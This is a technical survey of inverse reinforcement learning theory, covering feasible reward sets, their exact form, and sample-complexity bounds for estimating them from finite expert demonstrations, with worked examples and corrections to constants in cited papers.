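# Estimating feasible reward sets from finite expert demonstrations, and how far the estimates can be wrong

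## Inverse reinforcement learning and the many rewards that fit one behaviour

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which scores each thing an agent might do, and searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour of an agent, called the expert, and searches for a reward function under which that behaviour would be optimal. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function from optimal policies, and to economists of the 1970s who tried to infer utility functions from observed choices. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the problem the form that most later work uses.

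An observer who only wants to imitate the expert can copy its actions without learning its reward, but the copied behaviour is of little use outside the setting in which the expert acted. With a correct reward, the observer can also predict what the expert would do after the setting changes. For this reason, Cao and colleagues connect inverse reinforcement learning to the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when the conditions around them do.

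Inverse reinforcement learning is difficult because any behaviour fits many rewards. Since 2021, some theorists have therefore used a finite record of states and actions to estimate the whole set of rewards that explain the expert's behaviour, and have tried to bound the error in that estimate.

### Decision processes, values and advantages

The standard model of the expert's environment is the Markov decision process. Apart from its reward function, it consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a transition model p(s′ | s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The transition model gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, and the discount factor multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each state-action pair. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s.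 The policy's support in a state is the set of actions that have non-zero probability there.

The value V(s) of a policy is the total discounted reward it can expect from state s onwards. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the same total for an agent that first takes action a and follows the policy from then on. Each determines the other:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over s′

V(s) = Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a), summed over a

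The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is what the agent gains by playing a once in state s and then returning to its policy. A policy is optimal exactly when no action has a positive advantage in any state. Since V averages Q over the actions the policy plays, the advantages of those actions average to zero, so if none is positive, all must be zero. An optimal expert who plays more than one action in a state must therefore be indifferent between them.

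Many results are for undiscounted problems that stop after a fixed number of steps H, called the horizon. In these problems, the policy, reward and transition model may change from step to step. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, their total over H steps is at most H. In a problem with discount factor γ, their discounted total is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). So 1/(1 − γ) is the counterpart of H, and a discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of roughly 100 steps.

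### Expected return as an inner product

A policy's return depends on the reward only through how often the policy visits each state-action pair. The occupancy measure records this. Write Sₜ and Aₜ for the state and action at time t. Then

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries sum to one. To get the expected return J(π), write the expected reward at each time as a probability-weighted sum over pairs, then swap the order of the two sums:

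J(π) = Σₜ γᵗ Σₛₐ Pr(Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a) r(s, a) = Σₛₐ r(s, a) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a) = ⟨d, r⟩ / (1 − γ)

Here ⟨d, r⟩ is the inner product, the sum of each occupancy times its matching reward. If γ = 0.9 and an agent spends its first step in a pair with reward 1 and every later step in a pair with reward 0.5, the occupancies are 0.1 and 0.9, and the inner product is 0.55. The return is 0.55 / (1 − γ) = 5.5, matching the direct sum 1 + 0.5 × 9.

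*The Fundamental Theorem*, in the RL Theory lecture notes, leaves the measure unnormalised, so its entries add up to 1/(1 − γ), while *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek, 2024) normalises it and writes the return as ⟨d, r⟩. Dropping a positive constant never changes which policy is best, but it does change the size of any error measured in units of return, by a factor of ten in the example just given.

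The formula also has a geometric interpretation. The occupancy measures that policies can reach form a convex polytope, and a reward is a direction in the same space. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the point of the polytope that lies farthest in a given direction. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the expert's occupancy measure and looks for the directions in which no other point of the polytope lies farther.

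### The inverse problem

*Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) represents Ng and Russell's problem as a pair consisting of a decision process without a reward and an expert's policy πᴱ. A reward is feasible if πᴱ is optimal under it, and the feasible reward set contains every such reward. By the argument about advantages above, a reward is feasible exactly when the actions that πᴱ takes with positive probability have advantage zero and all other actions have advantage zero or less.

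This is stricter than the geometric picture because the conditions must hold in every state. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, note that the usual definition of an optimal policy is weaker, since it ignores states the agent can never reach. Under the stricter definition, the feasible set depends partly on what the expert would do in states that never appear in a recording of its ordinary behaviour.

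### What behaviour leaves open

The zero reward is feasible for every expert. All its values are zero, so all advantages are zero and every policy is optimal. Any constant reward also makes all advantages zero. If r is feasible, so are 2r and r/100, since multiplying a reward by a positive number multiplies every advantage by that number and doesn't change its sign.

A less obvious freedom goes by the name of potential shaping. Choose any function Φ of the state, the potential, and set

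r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s), summed over s′.

Along a trajectory, shaping adds, in expectation, γΦ(S₁) − Φ(S₀) to the discounted return at the first step, γ²Φ(S₂) − γΦ(S₁) at the second, and so on. Everything cancels except −Φ(S₀), which no action can affect. So V(s) and Q(s, a) both fall by Φ(s), and the advantages don't change. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They also proved a converse, that any transformation other than shaping and positive rescaling can make a suboptimal policy look optimal in some decision process.

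The converse is about transformations that must be safe in every environment. In one fixed environment, the ambiguity is wider. For example, a commuter who can reach work by bridge, tunnel or ferry might always take the bridge. Rewards of 1, 0.9 and −1 for the three routes fit this behaviour, and so do 1, −1 and 0.9. No rescaling or shaping turns one into the other, because they rank the tunnel and the ferry in opposite orders. This difference doesn't show in the commuter's behaviour while the bridge is open, but if the bridge closes, the first reward predicts the tunnel and the second predicts the ferry. Metelli and colleagues make the general point that seeing an expert play an action shows that the action is optimal, but not how bad the others are.

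More demonstrations of the same kind will not resolve this ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly what remains undetermined even with infinitely many demonstrations. It assumes that an optimal expert takes every optimal action with positive probability, so any action the expert never takes must be strictly worse. This assumption rules out the zero reward unless the expert takes every available action, but both of the commuter's rewards still fit the behaviour.

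An expert reveals more about its reward if it earns a bonus for randomness, because it then plays every action, and plays better ones more often. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk entries. Cao and colleagues count n(k − 1) independent numbers in the policy, since the probabilities in each state sum to one, so n entries remain free. For 100 states and 4 actions, the policy supplies 300 independent numbers for a reward with 400 entries, which leaves 100 free. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and colleagues (2021) object to using the constant reward as a stock proof that the problem is hopeless, because a constant reward does not explain every behaviour when experts are of this kind. An expert that simply maximises reward reveals less, since its action probabilities carry no information about the size of the advantages.

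The other way to learn more is to observe an expert with the same preferences under different conditions. Cao and colleagues show that observing such a randomising expert in two sufficiently different environments, or in some cases under two discount factors, can determine the reward up to a constant. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to choose the environments so that few demonstrations are enough. Most of the theory of feasible sets assumes a single environment, where the ambiguity remains.

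### Choosing one reward or estimating all of them

For two decades the usual response was to add a rule that selects one reward. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell characterised the full set of rewards for a given policy, then proposed using a linear programme to pick the one that best separates that policy from the alternatives. Maximum-margin methods, which Ratliff and co-authors introduced in 2006, similarly look for a reward under which the expert outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. Maximum-entropy methods, which Ziebart and co-authors introduced in 2008, treat the expert as noisy and fit the reward by assuming that the probability of a trajectory grows exponentially with its total reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004) pursued a weaker goal in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm may never find the expert's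 reward, but the policy it produces performs nearly as well as the expert's under that unknown reward.

All of these rules can work well in practice, but they are awkward for a theory of error because each defines success differently, and we can learn little about one rule from a bound for another. Metelli and colleagues therefore made the feasible set itself the target of estimation. They treat an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm as a choice function that picks one member of the set, so one can study how limited data affects the set before choosing a member. Ng and Russell had already described the set, but the 2021 work introduced the question of how far an estimate of it can be off when the transition model and the expert's policy come from samples.

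*Reward Compatibility* (2025) objects that no algorithm can output the feasible set, because it contains infinitely many rewards, and calls the framework "a mere theoretical tool". The first objection is less serious than it sounds, because the two conditions on advantages are enough to check whether any proposed reward belongs to the set. But even if the true and estimated sets are close together, a selection rule might pick quite different rewards from them. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, leave open how guarantees about the sets relate to guarantees about the selected rewards.

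### An expert with two actions

The smallest case that shows what can go wrong has one state, one step and two actions, with rewards r₁ and r₂ between −1 and 1. The expert plays action 1 with probability 1 − p and action 2 with probability p. There is no future to consider, so Q is just the reward and the value is (1 − p)r₁ + pr₂. Subtracting gives the advantages:

A(1) = p(r₁ − r₂)

A(2) = (1 − p)(r₂ − r₁)

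If p lies strictly between 0 and 1, both can be zero or less only when r₁ = r₂. If we plot every possible reward as a point (r₁, r₂) in a square, the feasible reward set is then the diagonal.

Suppose p = 0.05 and an observer records 20 actions. The chance that all 20 are action 1 is 0.95²⁰, about 36%. An observer with that record estimates that the expert always plays action 1, which requires only that action 2 be no better. The estimated feasible set is therefore r₁ ≥ r₂, a triangle that fills half the square, while the true set is only the diagonal r₁ = r₂, even though the estimated probabilities are wrong by only 0.05. If the record had contained both actions, the estimated set would have been exactly the diagonal, however inaccurate the frequencies.

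How much the diagonal and the triangle differ depends on the measure. The triangle contains the reward (1, −1), which gives action 1 the highest possible score and action 2 the lowest. The nearest point on the diagonal is (0, 0), which is off by 1 in both entries however small p is. But under (1, −1) the expert would earn 1 − 2p, when the best possible is 1. The shortfall is 2p, which is 0.1 here and approaches 0 as p shrinks.

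How the error is measured determines what can be guaranteed. An (ε, δ) guarantee means that the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the data. The sample complexity is the number of samples needed to meet that guarantee. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 in the example, if the error is the distance between rewards, the observer has to see both actions, and it takes 59 samples to bring the chance of missing action 2 below 0.05. If the error is the expert's shortfall, one sample is enough, because it shows action 1 with probability 0.95, and the shortfall under the worst reward in the resulting triangle is then exactly 0.1.

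## The exact form of the feasible reward set

The test for feasibility, advantage zero for the actions the expert plays and zero or less for all others, can check a proposed reward, but it doesn't generate feasible rewards. It also makes errors hard to trace, because the expert's policy and the transition model both enter through the value function. In 2021, Metelli and colleagues turned the test into a formula that keeps the two apart:

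r(s, a) = −ζ(s, a) · 1[πᴱ(a | s) = 0] + V(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over s′

The indicator 1[πᴱ(a | s) = 0] equals 1 if the expert never takes action a in state s, and 0 otherwise. A reward is feasible exactly when it has this form for some function V of the state and some nonnegative function ζ of the state and action.

### From the test to the formula

Suppose r is feasible, and let V and Q be the expert's values under it. By the definition of Q, the reward is Q(s, a) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′). Adding and subtracting V(s) gives

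r(s, a) = [Q(s, a) − V(s)] + V(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

The bracket is the advantage, so by the test it equals −ζ times the indicator for some ζ ≥ 0.

The converse needs more care, because V is now an arbitrary function and may have nothing to do with the expert's values. Pick any V and any ζ ≥ 0, define r by the formula, and average r over the actions the expert plays in s. The indicator is zero for all of them, so the ζ term drops out. What remains, after moving one term across, is

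V(s) = Σ πᴱ(a | s) [r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)].

Since γ is below 1, the expert's value function is the only solution to this equation, so V is the expert's value function. Then Q(s, a) is V(s) minus ζ(s, a) times the indicator, and the advantages pass the test.

For an action the expert doesn't play, ζ(s, a) is the loss from playing it once and then returning to the expert's policy. The terms in V are potential shaping with potential −V, so every feasible reward is a penalty on unplayed actions plus shaping. The feasible set depends on the policy only through which actions have probability zero, and on the transition model only through the shaping term.

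A feasible reward determines both V and the penalties, so the dimension of the set is the number of values of V plus the number of penalties. With 100 states and 4 actions, an expert who always plays a single action in each state leaves 300 state-action pairs unplayed. Those 300 penalties and the 100 values of V add up to 400, which is also the number of entries in the reward. If the expert mixes two actions in ten of the states, ten penalties disappear and the dimension falls to 390. The same count explains the jump from diagonal to triangle in the two-action example. When the expert mixes both actions, only V is free, so the set is a line. If the record misses action 2, the penalty for that action adds a second dimension.

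If every unplayed action has a strictly negative advantage, an optimal policy can use only the actions the expert plays. Metelli and colleagues add that the expert's policy is then the only optimal one, but this holds only if the expert plays one action per state. If the expert mixes several actions in a state, any other mixture of the same actions is also optimal.

### Finite horizons and the size of the terms

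In a problem that stops after H steps, the formula for step h is

rₕ(s, a) = −ζₕ(s, a) · 1[πₕᴱ(a | s) = 0] + Vₕ(s) − Σ pₕ(s′ | s, a) Vₕ₊₁(s′),

where V is zero after the last step. This end condition does the work that γ < 1 did before, because one can compute the values backwards from the last step.

*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) extended the formula to this case, but its lemma has a plus sign in front of the transition term where there should be a minus sign. In a problem with one state, one action and a reward of 1 at each of two steps, the values are V₁ = 2 and V₂ = 1. A minus sign gives the correct first reward, 2 − 1 = 1, whereas a plus sign gives 3. The paper's proof starts from the correct identity, and Metelli and colleagues gave the lemma with a minus sign in 2023.

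If rewards lie between −1 and 1, then |Vₕ| ≤ H − h + 1, because H − h + 1 steps remain. The 2023 lemma puts the same limit on ζₕ, but this is too small. In a one-step problem with rewards 1 and −1, an expert who takes the better action has V = 1, and the other action has ζ = 2, although H − h + 1 is 1. In general, ζ is the difference between two values that can lie at opposite ends of their range, so the correct limit is 2(H − h + 1). The limit in the discounted version from 2021 must also be doubled, from Rmax/(1 − γ) to 2Rmax/(1 − γ), for rewards between −Rmax and Rmax. Lindner and colleagues don't need to double the limit because their rewards, and therefore their values, are never negative.

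Zhao and colleagues also use the smaller limit. They treat the formula as a "reward mapping" from pairs (V, ζ) to rewards and use it to measure distances between sets. They state in a lemma that the mapping yields every feasible reward between −1 and 1 when ζₕ goes up to H − h + 1. The one-step reward (1, −1) is a counterexample, and doubling the range of ζ fixes the lemma. These corrections change constants in the error bounds but not how the bounds grow with the horizon.

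Even the correct limits on V and ζ are necessary but not sufficient. In the one-step problem, V = −1 and ζ = 2 satisfy them but give the unplayed action a reward of −3, which is outside the allowed range.

### Two rewards for the same expert

Take γ = 0.9 and two states. In s0, the agent can stay where it is or go to s1, and the expert goes. The state s1 is absorbing, meaning that an agent who enters it never leaves, and it has only one action. The formula gives the reward's three entries:

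r(go) = V(s0) − 0.9 V(s1)

r(stay) = −ζ(stay) + V(s0) − 0.9 V(s0) = −ζ(stay) + 0.1 V(s0)

r(s1) = V(s1) − 0.9 V(s1) = 0.1 V(s1)

With V(s0) = 9, V(s1) = 10 and ζ(stay) = 0.9, these come to 0, 0 and 1, so the agent earns 1 per step in s1 and nothing elsewhere. With V = 0 in both states and ζ(stay) = 1, they come to 0, −1 and 0, so the only nonzero reward is a penalty of 1 for choosing stay. Both rewards are feasible, and the expert's policy is the only optimal policy under each.

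A reward of the second kind exists for every expert. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) point out in *Offline Inverse RL* that one can assign 0 to the expert's actions and −1 to all others. Setting V = 0 removes the transition term, so an observer can write down this reward without knowing anything about the environment. But it contains no more information than the policy does. If the environment changes so that "stay" leads to s1 and "go" leaves the agent in s0, the best policy under the first reward is now to choose "stay" and reach s1, while under the second it is still to choose "go" and remain in s0 for ever.

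### A cone, and a polytope once rewards have limits

Solving the three equations for ζ(stay) gives 0.1 r(go) + 0.9 r(s1) − r(stay). V can be anything, so the only requirement is that this number is not negative:

r(stay) ≤ 0.1 r(go) + 0.9 r(s1)

If we plot rewards as points in three dimensions, the feasible ones fill the half of space on one side of a plane through the zero reward.

With more states and actions there are more such conditions, but they remain linear. Adding two feasible rewards adds their V and ζ terms, and multiplying a feasible reward by a positive number scales both terms by that number. The results are feasible, so the set is a convex cone. In some directions the cone extends without end both ways, because V can rise or fall. In others it extends only one way, because the reward of an unplayed action can always fall but can't always rise. Averages of feasible rewards are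 also feasible, because the set is convex. For example, the commuter's two rewards for bridge, tunnel and ferry average to (1, −0.05, −0.05), a feasible reward that makes the tunnel and the ferry equally good.

Requiring every entry to lie between −1 and 1 reduces the cone to a polytope, a bounded region with flat faces and finitely many corners. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) instead allows only non-negative rewards whose entries add up to one. Any non-constant reward can be shifted and rescaled to meet this condition, and neither change affects feasibility. The condition excludes the zero reward but still allows a constant reward.

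A given reward belongs to the set if and only if some V and ζ ≥ 0 satisfy the linear equations. This is a linear feasibility problem, but it doesn't require a linear programme when the whole reward is known. One can solve a linear system with one equation per state for the expert's values, then check the sign of each advantage. A linear programme becomes useful when part of the reward is unknown, for instance when an observer knows the cost of fuel and wants a feasible reward that agrees with it.

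### Optimal from the start instead of everywhere

The inequality for the two-state example also follows from occupancy measures, written here with the pairs in the order go, stay, s1 and with the agent starting in s0. The expert spends a tenth of its discounted time on "go" and the rest in s1, so its occupancy measure is (0.1, 0, 0.9). An agent that always stays has (0, 1, 0), and every other policy's occupancy measure lies on the line segment between these two. The expert earns at least as much as any other policy exactly when 0.1 r(go) + 0.9 r(s1) ≥ r(stay).

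In the general occupancy form, a reward r is feasible if ⟨d, r⟩ ≤ ⟨dᴱ, r⟩ for every attainable occupancy measure d, where dᴱ is the expert's. Equivalently, the expert's exploitability under r is zero. Exploitability is the most an agent could gain by deviating from its policy, which Çelikok and colleagues write as the largest attainable ⟨d, r⟩ minus ⟨dᴱ, r⟩.

There are infinitely many occupancy measures to compare, but Kim and colleagues use linear programming duality to replace the comparison with a search for one function V. Suppose some V satisfies

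V(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ≥ r(s, a) for every s and a.

Multiplying each inequality by d(s, a) and summing gives ⟨d, r⟩ on the right. The left side reduces to (1 − γ) times the average of V over the starting states, because the discounted time an agent spends in a state must equal what flows in from state-action pairs plus what starts there. This number doesn't depend on the policy, so it is an upper bound on what any policy can earn. An expert that reaches the bound is optimal. Conversely, duality guarantees that if the expert is optimal, some V makes the bound equal to what the expert earns.

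Let ζ(s, a) be the gap between the two sides of the inequality. The expert reaches the ceiling only if this gap is zero for every state-action pair it visits. This gives the formula from the beginning of the section, except that 1[dᴱ(s, a) = 0], which equals 1 when the expert never visits the pair, replaces 1[πᴱ(a | s) = 0], which equals 1 when the expert never plays action a in state s.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a more general theorem that covers experts with a bonus for randomness and experts under safety constraints. Each binding constraint adds another one-way direction to the set. In their example, a rule caps the probability of the second of two actions at 3/4, and an expert with such a bonus and rewards of 0 and 2 chooses that action with probability 3/4. An observer who overlooks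 the cap infers that the second action's reward is higher by about 1.1. An observer who accounts for the cap finds that any difference at least that large fits, including the true difference of 2.

The two indicators agree in every state the expert visits. In an unvisited state, the new indicator equals 1 for every action, so the actions the expert would have played there do not restrict the reward. Every reward that is feasible under the advantage form is therefore also feasible under the occupancy form. Lazzati and colleagues prove this for finite horizons and show that the two sets are equal if the expert reaches every state at every step. The occupancy set is strictly larger if an unvisited state has more than one available action.

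### One unvisited state

To see the difference, add a third state, s2, to the example. From s0 the agent can now take a detour to s2, where it can either return to s1 or loiter, which keeps it in s2. The expert still goes straight from s0 to s1, but it would return to s1 if it were in s2. Let the reward be 0.5 per step in s1, c per step of loitering, and 0 for everything else.

The expert earns 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 from s1 onwards, so going straight to s1 from s0 is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Returning from s2 is also worth 4.5. Loitering once and then returning is worth c + 0.9 × 4.5 = c + 4.05. The advantage form requires this to be no more than 4.5, so c can be at most 0.45.

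Under the occupancy form, loitering in s2 may be worth more than returning, as long as the detour from s0 is no better than the expert's path. Loitering for ever is worth 10c in s2 and 9c from s0, so the condition is 9c ≤ 4.5, or c ≤ 0.5. With c = 0.48, loitering for ever is worth 4.8 in s2, more than the 4.5 from returning, so the expert's policy is not optimal there. But the detour is worth only 4.32 from s0, so the expert's policy, which never takes it, is still optimal from the start.

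Checking the expert's advantages in visited states alone is not enough to test the occupancy form. With c = 0.8, the detour looks unattractive if the expert is assumed to return from s2, since it is then worth only 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05. But an agent who stayed in s2 would earn 7.2, so the expert's policy isn't optimal even from s0. The characterisation by Lazzati and colleagues accounts for this by requiring the advantage conditions in visited states to hold for every policy that agrees with the expert there, whatever it does elsewhere.

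Which set to use depends on the purpose and the data. If the aim is to find a policy that performs well from the usual starting states, the expert's behaviour in s2 doesn't matter, so *Reward Compatibility* defines the feasible set by optimality from the start. But if the reward has to predict behaviour after a change that puts the agent in s2, the advantage form rules out mistakes that the occupancy form permits, provided that the observer can ask the expert what it would do there. Membership in the larger set, given by the occupancy form, still depends on where the detour leads, which recordings of the expert don't show because the expert never takes it.

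## Estimating the expert's occupancy and policy from counts

An observer must usually estimate two inputs to the formula for the feasible set: the expert's policy and the transition model. The occupancy form also requires the expert's occupancy measure. The standard estimates of all three are relative frequencies.

Suppose a record holds n state-action pairs from the expert. Let N(s, a) be the number of times the pair (s, a) occurs, and N(s) the number of pairs with state s. With a hat marking an estimate,

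d̂(s, a) = N(s, a) / n

π̂(a | s) = N(s, a) / N(s)

The policy estimate is also d̂(s, a) / d̂(s), where d̂(s) is the sum of d̂(s, a) over the actions. For the transition model, the observer has to record next states as well. If M(s, a) recorded transitions begin with the pair (s, a), and M(s, a, s′) of them end in s′, then

p̂(s′ | s, a) = M(s, a, s′) / M(s, a)

Çelikok and colleagues assume that the transition model is known and that the data are n independent draws from the expert's occupancy measure. Metelli and colleagues (2023) assume a generative model, which lets the learner sample both the next state for any state-action pair and the expert's action in any state. The learner therefore has no occupancy measure to estimate, and it chooses how much data to collect in each state.

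### One pair per trajectory

Stopping the expert at a geometric random time gives a single draw from the occupancy measure d. After each action, the process stops with probability 1 − γ, so it stops at time t with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ. These probabilities are the weights in the definition of d, so the state-action pair at the stopping time is a draw from d. For the next draw, the expert starts again from a fresh initial state.

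This procedure is wasteful because each draw takes 1/(1 − γ) steps of behaviour on average and keeps only one of them. With γ = 0.99, 3,000 draws require about 300,000 steps.

An observer who keeps every step can misestimate the expert's occupancy by giving all steps equal weight. In the two-state example, the expert chooses "go" only once, so that state-action pair has frequency 0.01 in a trajectory of 100 steps, although its occupancy with γ = 0.9 is 0.1. Weighting the step at time t by (1 − γ)γᵗ corrects this, except that the steps after the recording ends, which have total weight γ¹⁰⁰, are missing.

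The other mistake is to treat the steps as independent. Suppose an expert starts in one of two absorbing states with equal probability. A trajectory of a million steps never leaves its starting state, so it provides only one independent sample for estimating the occupancy. The estimated occupancies are 1 and 0, while the true ones are both 1/2.

Keeping every step does no harm if the steps are weighted correctly and n counts trajectories instead of steps. The weighted frequency from one trajectory is the average of the single-pair draw over all possible stopping times, so its variance is never larger than that of the single draw. In the two-state example, one long trajectory gives the exact occupancy. The policy is even easier to estimate from correlated data, because the expert draws a new action from π(· | s) at every visit to s, regardless of what happened before.

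### The largest error

How large n must be depends on which error has to be small. Number the state-action pairs from 1 to k, and let the largest error be the maximum of |d̂(i) − d(i)| over all pairs. Canonne (2020), in *A short note on learning discrete distributions*, bounds it through the cumulative sums F(i) = d(1) + … + d(i). The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality states that, for n independent draws,

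Pr(largest error in F above ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Each d(i) is the difference F(i) − F(i − 1), so its error can be twice the largest error in F. An error above ε in some d(i) thus requires an error above ε/2 in F, and replacing ε by ε/2 gives

Pr(largest error in d above ε) ≤ 2 exp(−nε²/2)

The right side is at most δ once n ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2/δ). For ε = δ = 0.05, this comes to 2,952 draws, regardless of the number of pairs.

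A lemma in the first version of the paper by Çelikok and colleagues cites Canonne's note but states the bound as 2 exp(−2nε²), which would require only 738 draws. This bound omits the factor of 2 between the errors in F and in d. It is correct for two pairs, because their errors are equal and opposite, but it can fail for more. For example, after a single draw from 50 equally likely pairs, the drawn pair has an estimated frequency of 1 and a true probability of 0.02, so the largest error is always 0.98. According to the lemma, the probability of an error above 0.97 is at most about 0.30.

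The counterexample doesn't show that 738 draws are too few. With 50 equally likely pairs and 738 draws, each frequency has a standard deviation of about 0.005, so an error of 0.05 is nearly ten standard deviations. Even for a pair with probability 1/2, the chance of such an error is below 1%. But proving that 738 draws are enough would require a finer argument than the one behind the lemma.

There are better bounds than the corrected one. *Distribution Estimation under the Infinity Norm* (Kontorovich and Painsky, 2025) starts from a baseline bound of √(1/n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) on the largest error, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ for any number of pairs. This bound needs 1,979 draws. For a small problem, an elementary argument needs even fewer. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent bounded numbers strays from its mean, shows that each pair's error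 exceeds ε with probability at most 2 exp(−2nε²). Adding up these probabilities for 50 pairs gives 100 exp(−2nε²), which falls below 0.05 at 1,521 draws. At δ = 0.05, the bound based on cumulative sums needs fewer draws than this one only when there are more than 64,000 pairs.

All these figures allow for the worst distribution, in which some pair has probability near 1/2. When no pair is common, the frequencies vary much less, and Kontorovich and Painsky's main results use this to give bounds that the observer can compute from the sample.

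### The total error

Expected return is an inner product over all pairs, so small errors in many pairs can add up. With 2,952 draws from 50 equally likely pairs, the typical error in one pair is about 0.002, but the absolute errors sum to about 0.10. Arguments about return therefore usually need the total error, the sum of |d̂(i) − d(i)| over all pairs.

The overestimates and the underestimates balance, because both d̂ and d sum to one. So if the total error exceeds ε, there is a set B of pairs whose combined frequency exceeds its true probability by more than ε/2. For one fixed set, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of this by exp(−2n(ε/2)²) = exp(−nε²/2). There are 2ᵏ sets, so

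Pr(total error above ε) ≤ 2ᵏ exp(−nε²/2)

Weissman and co-authors published essentially this bound in 2003, with 2ᵏ − 2 in place of 2ᵏ because the estimated probabilities of the empty set and the full set are always exact. Solving for n gives n ≥ (2/ε²)(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)). With 50 pairs and ε = δ = 0.05, that is 30,123 draws, about ten times as many as the corrected bound requires for the largest error.

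The proof requires only that each draw contribute an independent number between 0 and 1 whose mean is the true probability of B. A complete weighted trajectory also contributes such a number, so the bound still holds when the data within a trajectory are correlated, with n as the number of trajectories.

Most of the increase from 2,952 to 30,123 is unavoidable. If the 50 pairs are equally likely, it takes about 12,500 draws to bring even the average total error down to 0.05. Canonne shows that, up to a constant factor, any estimator needs at least (k + ln(1/δ))/ε² draws in the worst case. Canonne's other proof bounds the average total error by √(k/n), then bounds the fluctuation around that average. Applied directly to the total error, this argument gives a sample size of (√k + √(2 ln(1/δ)))²/ε². For 50 pairs this is 36,244, which is worse than Weissman's 30,123, but it becomes better than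 Weissman's bound when there are more than about 160 pairs.

Bounds that depend on k also cannot cover infinitely many pairs. *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020) deals with that case by replacing k with a quantity that depends on the distribution.

Weissman's bound also applies to the transition model, separately for each state-action pair, with k as the number of possible next states. For ten next states and ε = δ = 0.05, it requires 7,942 samples from each pair. The exact form above gives a sample size that scales with S + log(1/δ), where S is the number of states. Metelli and colleagues remark that Weissman's bound would lead to S log(1/δ) instead, and they use a different bound to get the sum. The product appears only in a common simplification, which replaces 2ˢ/δ with the larger (2/δ)ˢ and raises the requirement to 29,511 samples.

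The bound that Metelli and colleagues use instead, from Jonsson and co-authors (2020), also holds for all sample sizes at once, so a learner can check its accuracy after every sample and stop once that accuracy is sufficient. But the bound includes an extra logarithmic factor, and in the example with ten next states it falls to 0.05 only after about 74,600 samples.

### Actions missing from the record

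The feasible set depends on the policy only through its support. None of the bounds so far guarantees that the estimated support is correct, because estimating 0 for an action of probability 0.01 drops that action from the support but is an error of only 0.01.

If the expert plays an action with probability p in some state, the chance that the action is absent from n draws in that state is (1 − p)ⁿ. To bring this down to δ, the observer needs

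n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − p))

If the expert takes an action with probability p = 0.01 in some state, an observer needs 299 draws from that state to see the action at least once with probability 1 − δ = 0.95. If the state has occupancy 0.02, the state-action pair has occupancy 0.0002, and an observer who samples from the occupancy measure needs 14,978 draws in total. After the 2,952 draws that guarantee a small maximum error, the action is still missing from the sample with probability 0.55.

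A small total error limits the combined probability of the pairs missing from the record, but it doesn't guarantee that every action the expert plays appears there. Missing pairs have an estimated frequency of zero, so their combined true probability, known as the missing mass, counts in full towards the total error. The pairs in the record are together overestimated by the same amount, so a total error of 0.05 limits the missing mass to 0.025. A single rare action can easily fall within that limit. If the expert plays an action with probability 0.001 in a state of occupancy 0.01, that pair is absent from 30,123 draws with probability 0.74.

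Plain frequencies can omit actions from the support but can't add any, because every action in an accurate record is in the support. If the expert plays a single action in each state, one observation per state is enough to identify the support. Metelli and colleagues assume such an expert in their 2021 paper and so avoid the problem of omitted actions.

For experts who randomize between actions, Metelli and colleagues (2023) assume a known constant π_min such that the expert plays each action with probability either zero or at least π_min. The formula above then applies with p = π_min. In a problem with ten states and five actions, dividing δ by 50 is enough to cover all 50 pairs at once. With π_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that means 688 draws in each state, or 6,880 altogether. The paper's lemma states the condition on n backwards, allowing mistakes when n is large and excluding them when n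 is small, but its proof contains the correct calculation.

Metelli and colleagues also prove that some assumption of this kind is necessary. They compare an expert who always plays the same action with one who, in a single state, plays a second action with probability π_min. In n draws from that state, the second expert's record looks exactly like the first's with probability (1 − π_min)ⁿ, and yet their feasible sets are far apart. Since the second action could be in any state, the learner has to look for it everywhere. For policies that don't change from step to step, a learner with an (ε, δ) guarantee on the distance between the sets needs, on average, at least

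S log(1/δ) / (4 log(1/(1 − π_min)))

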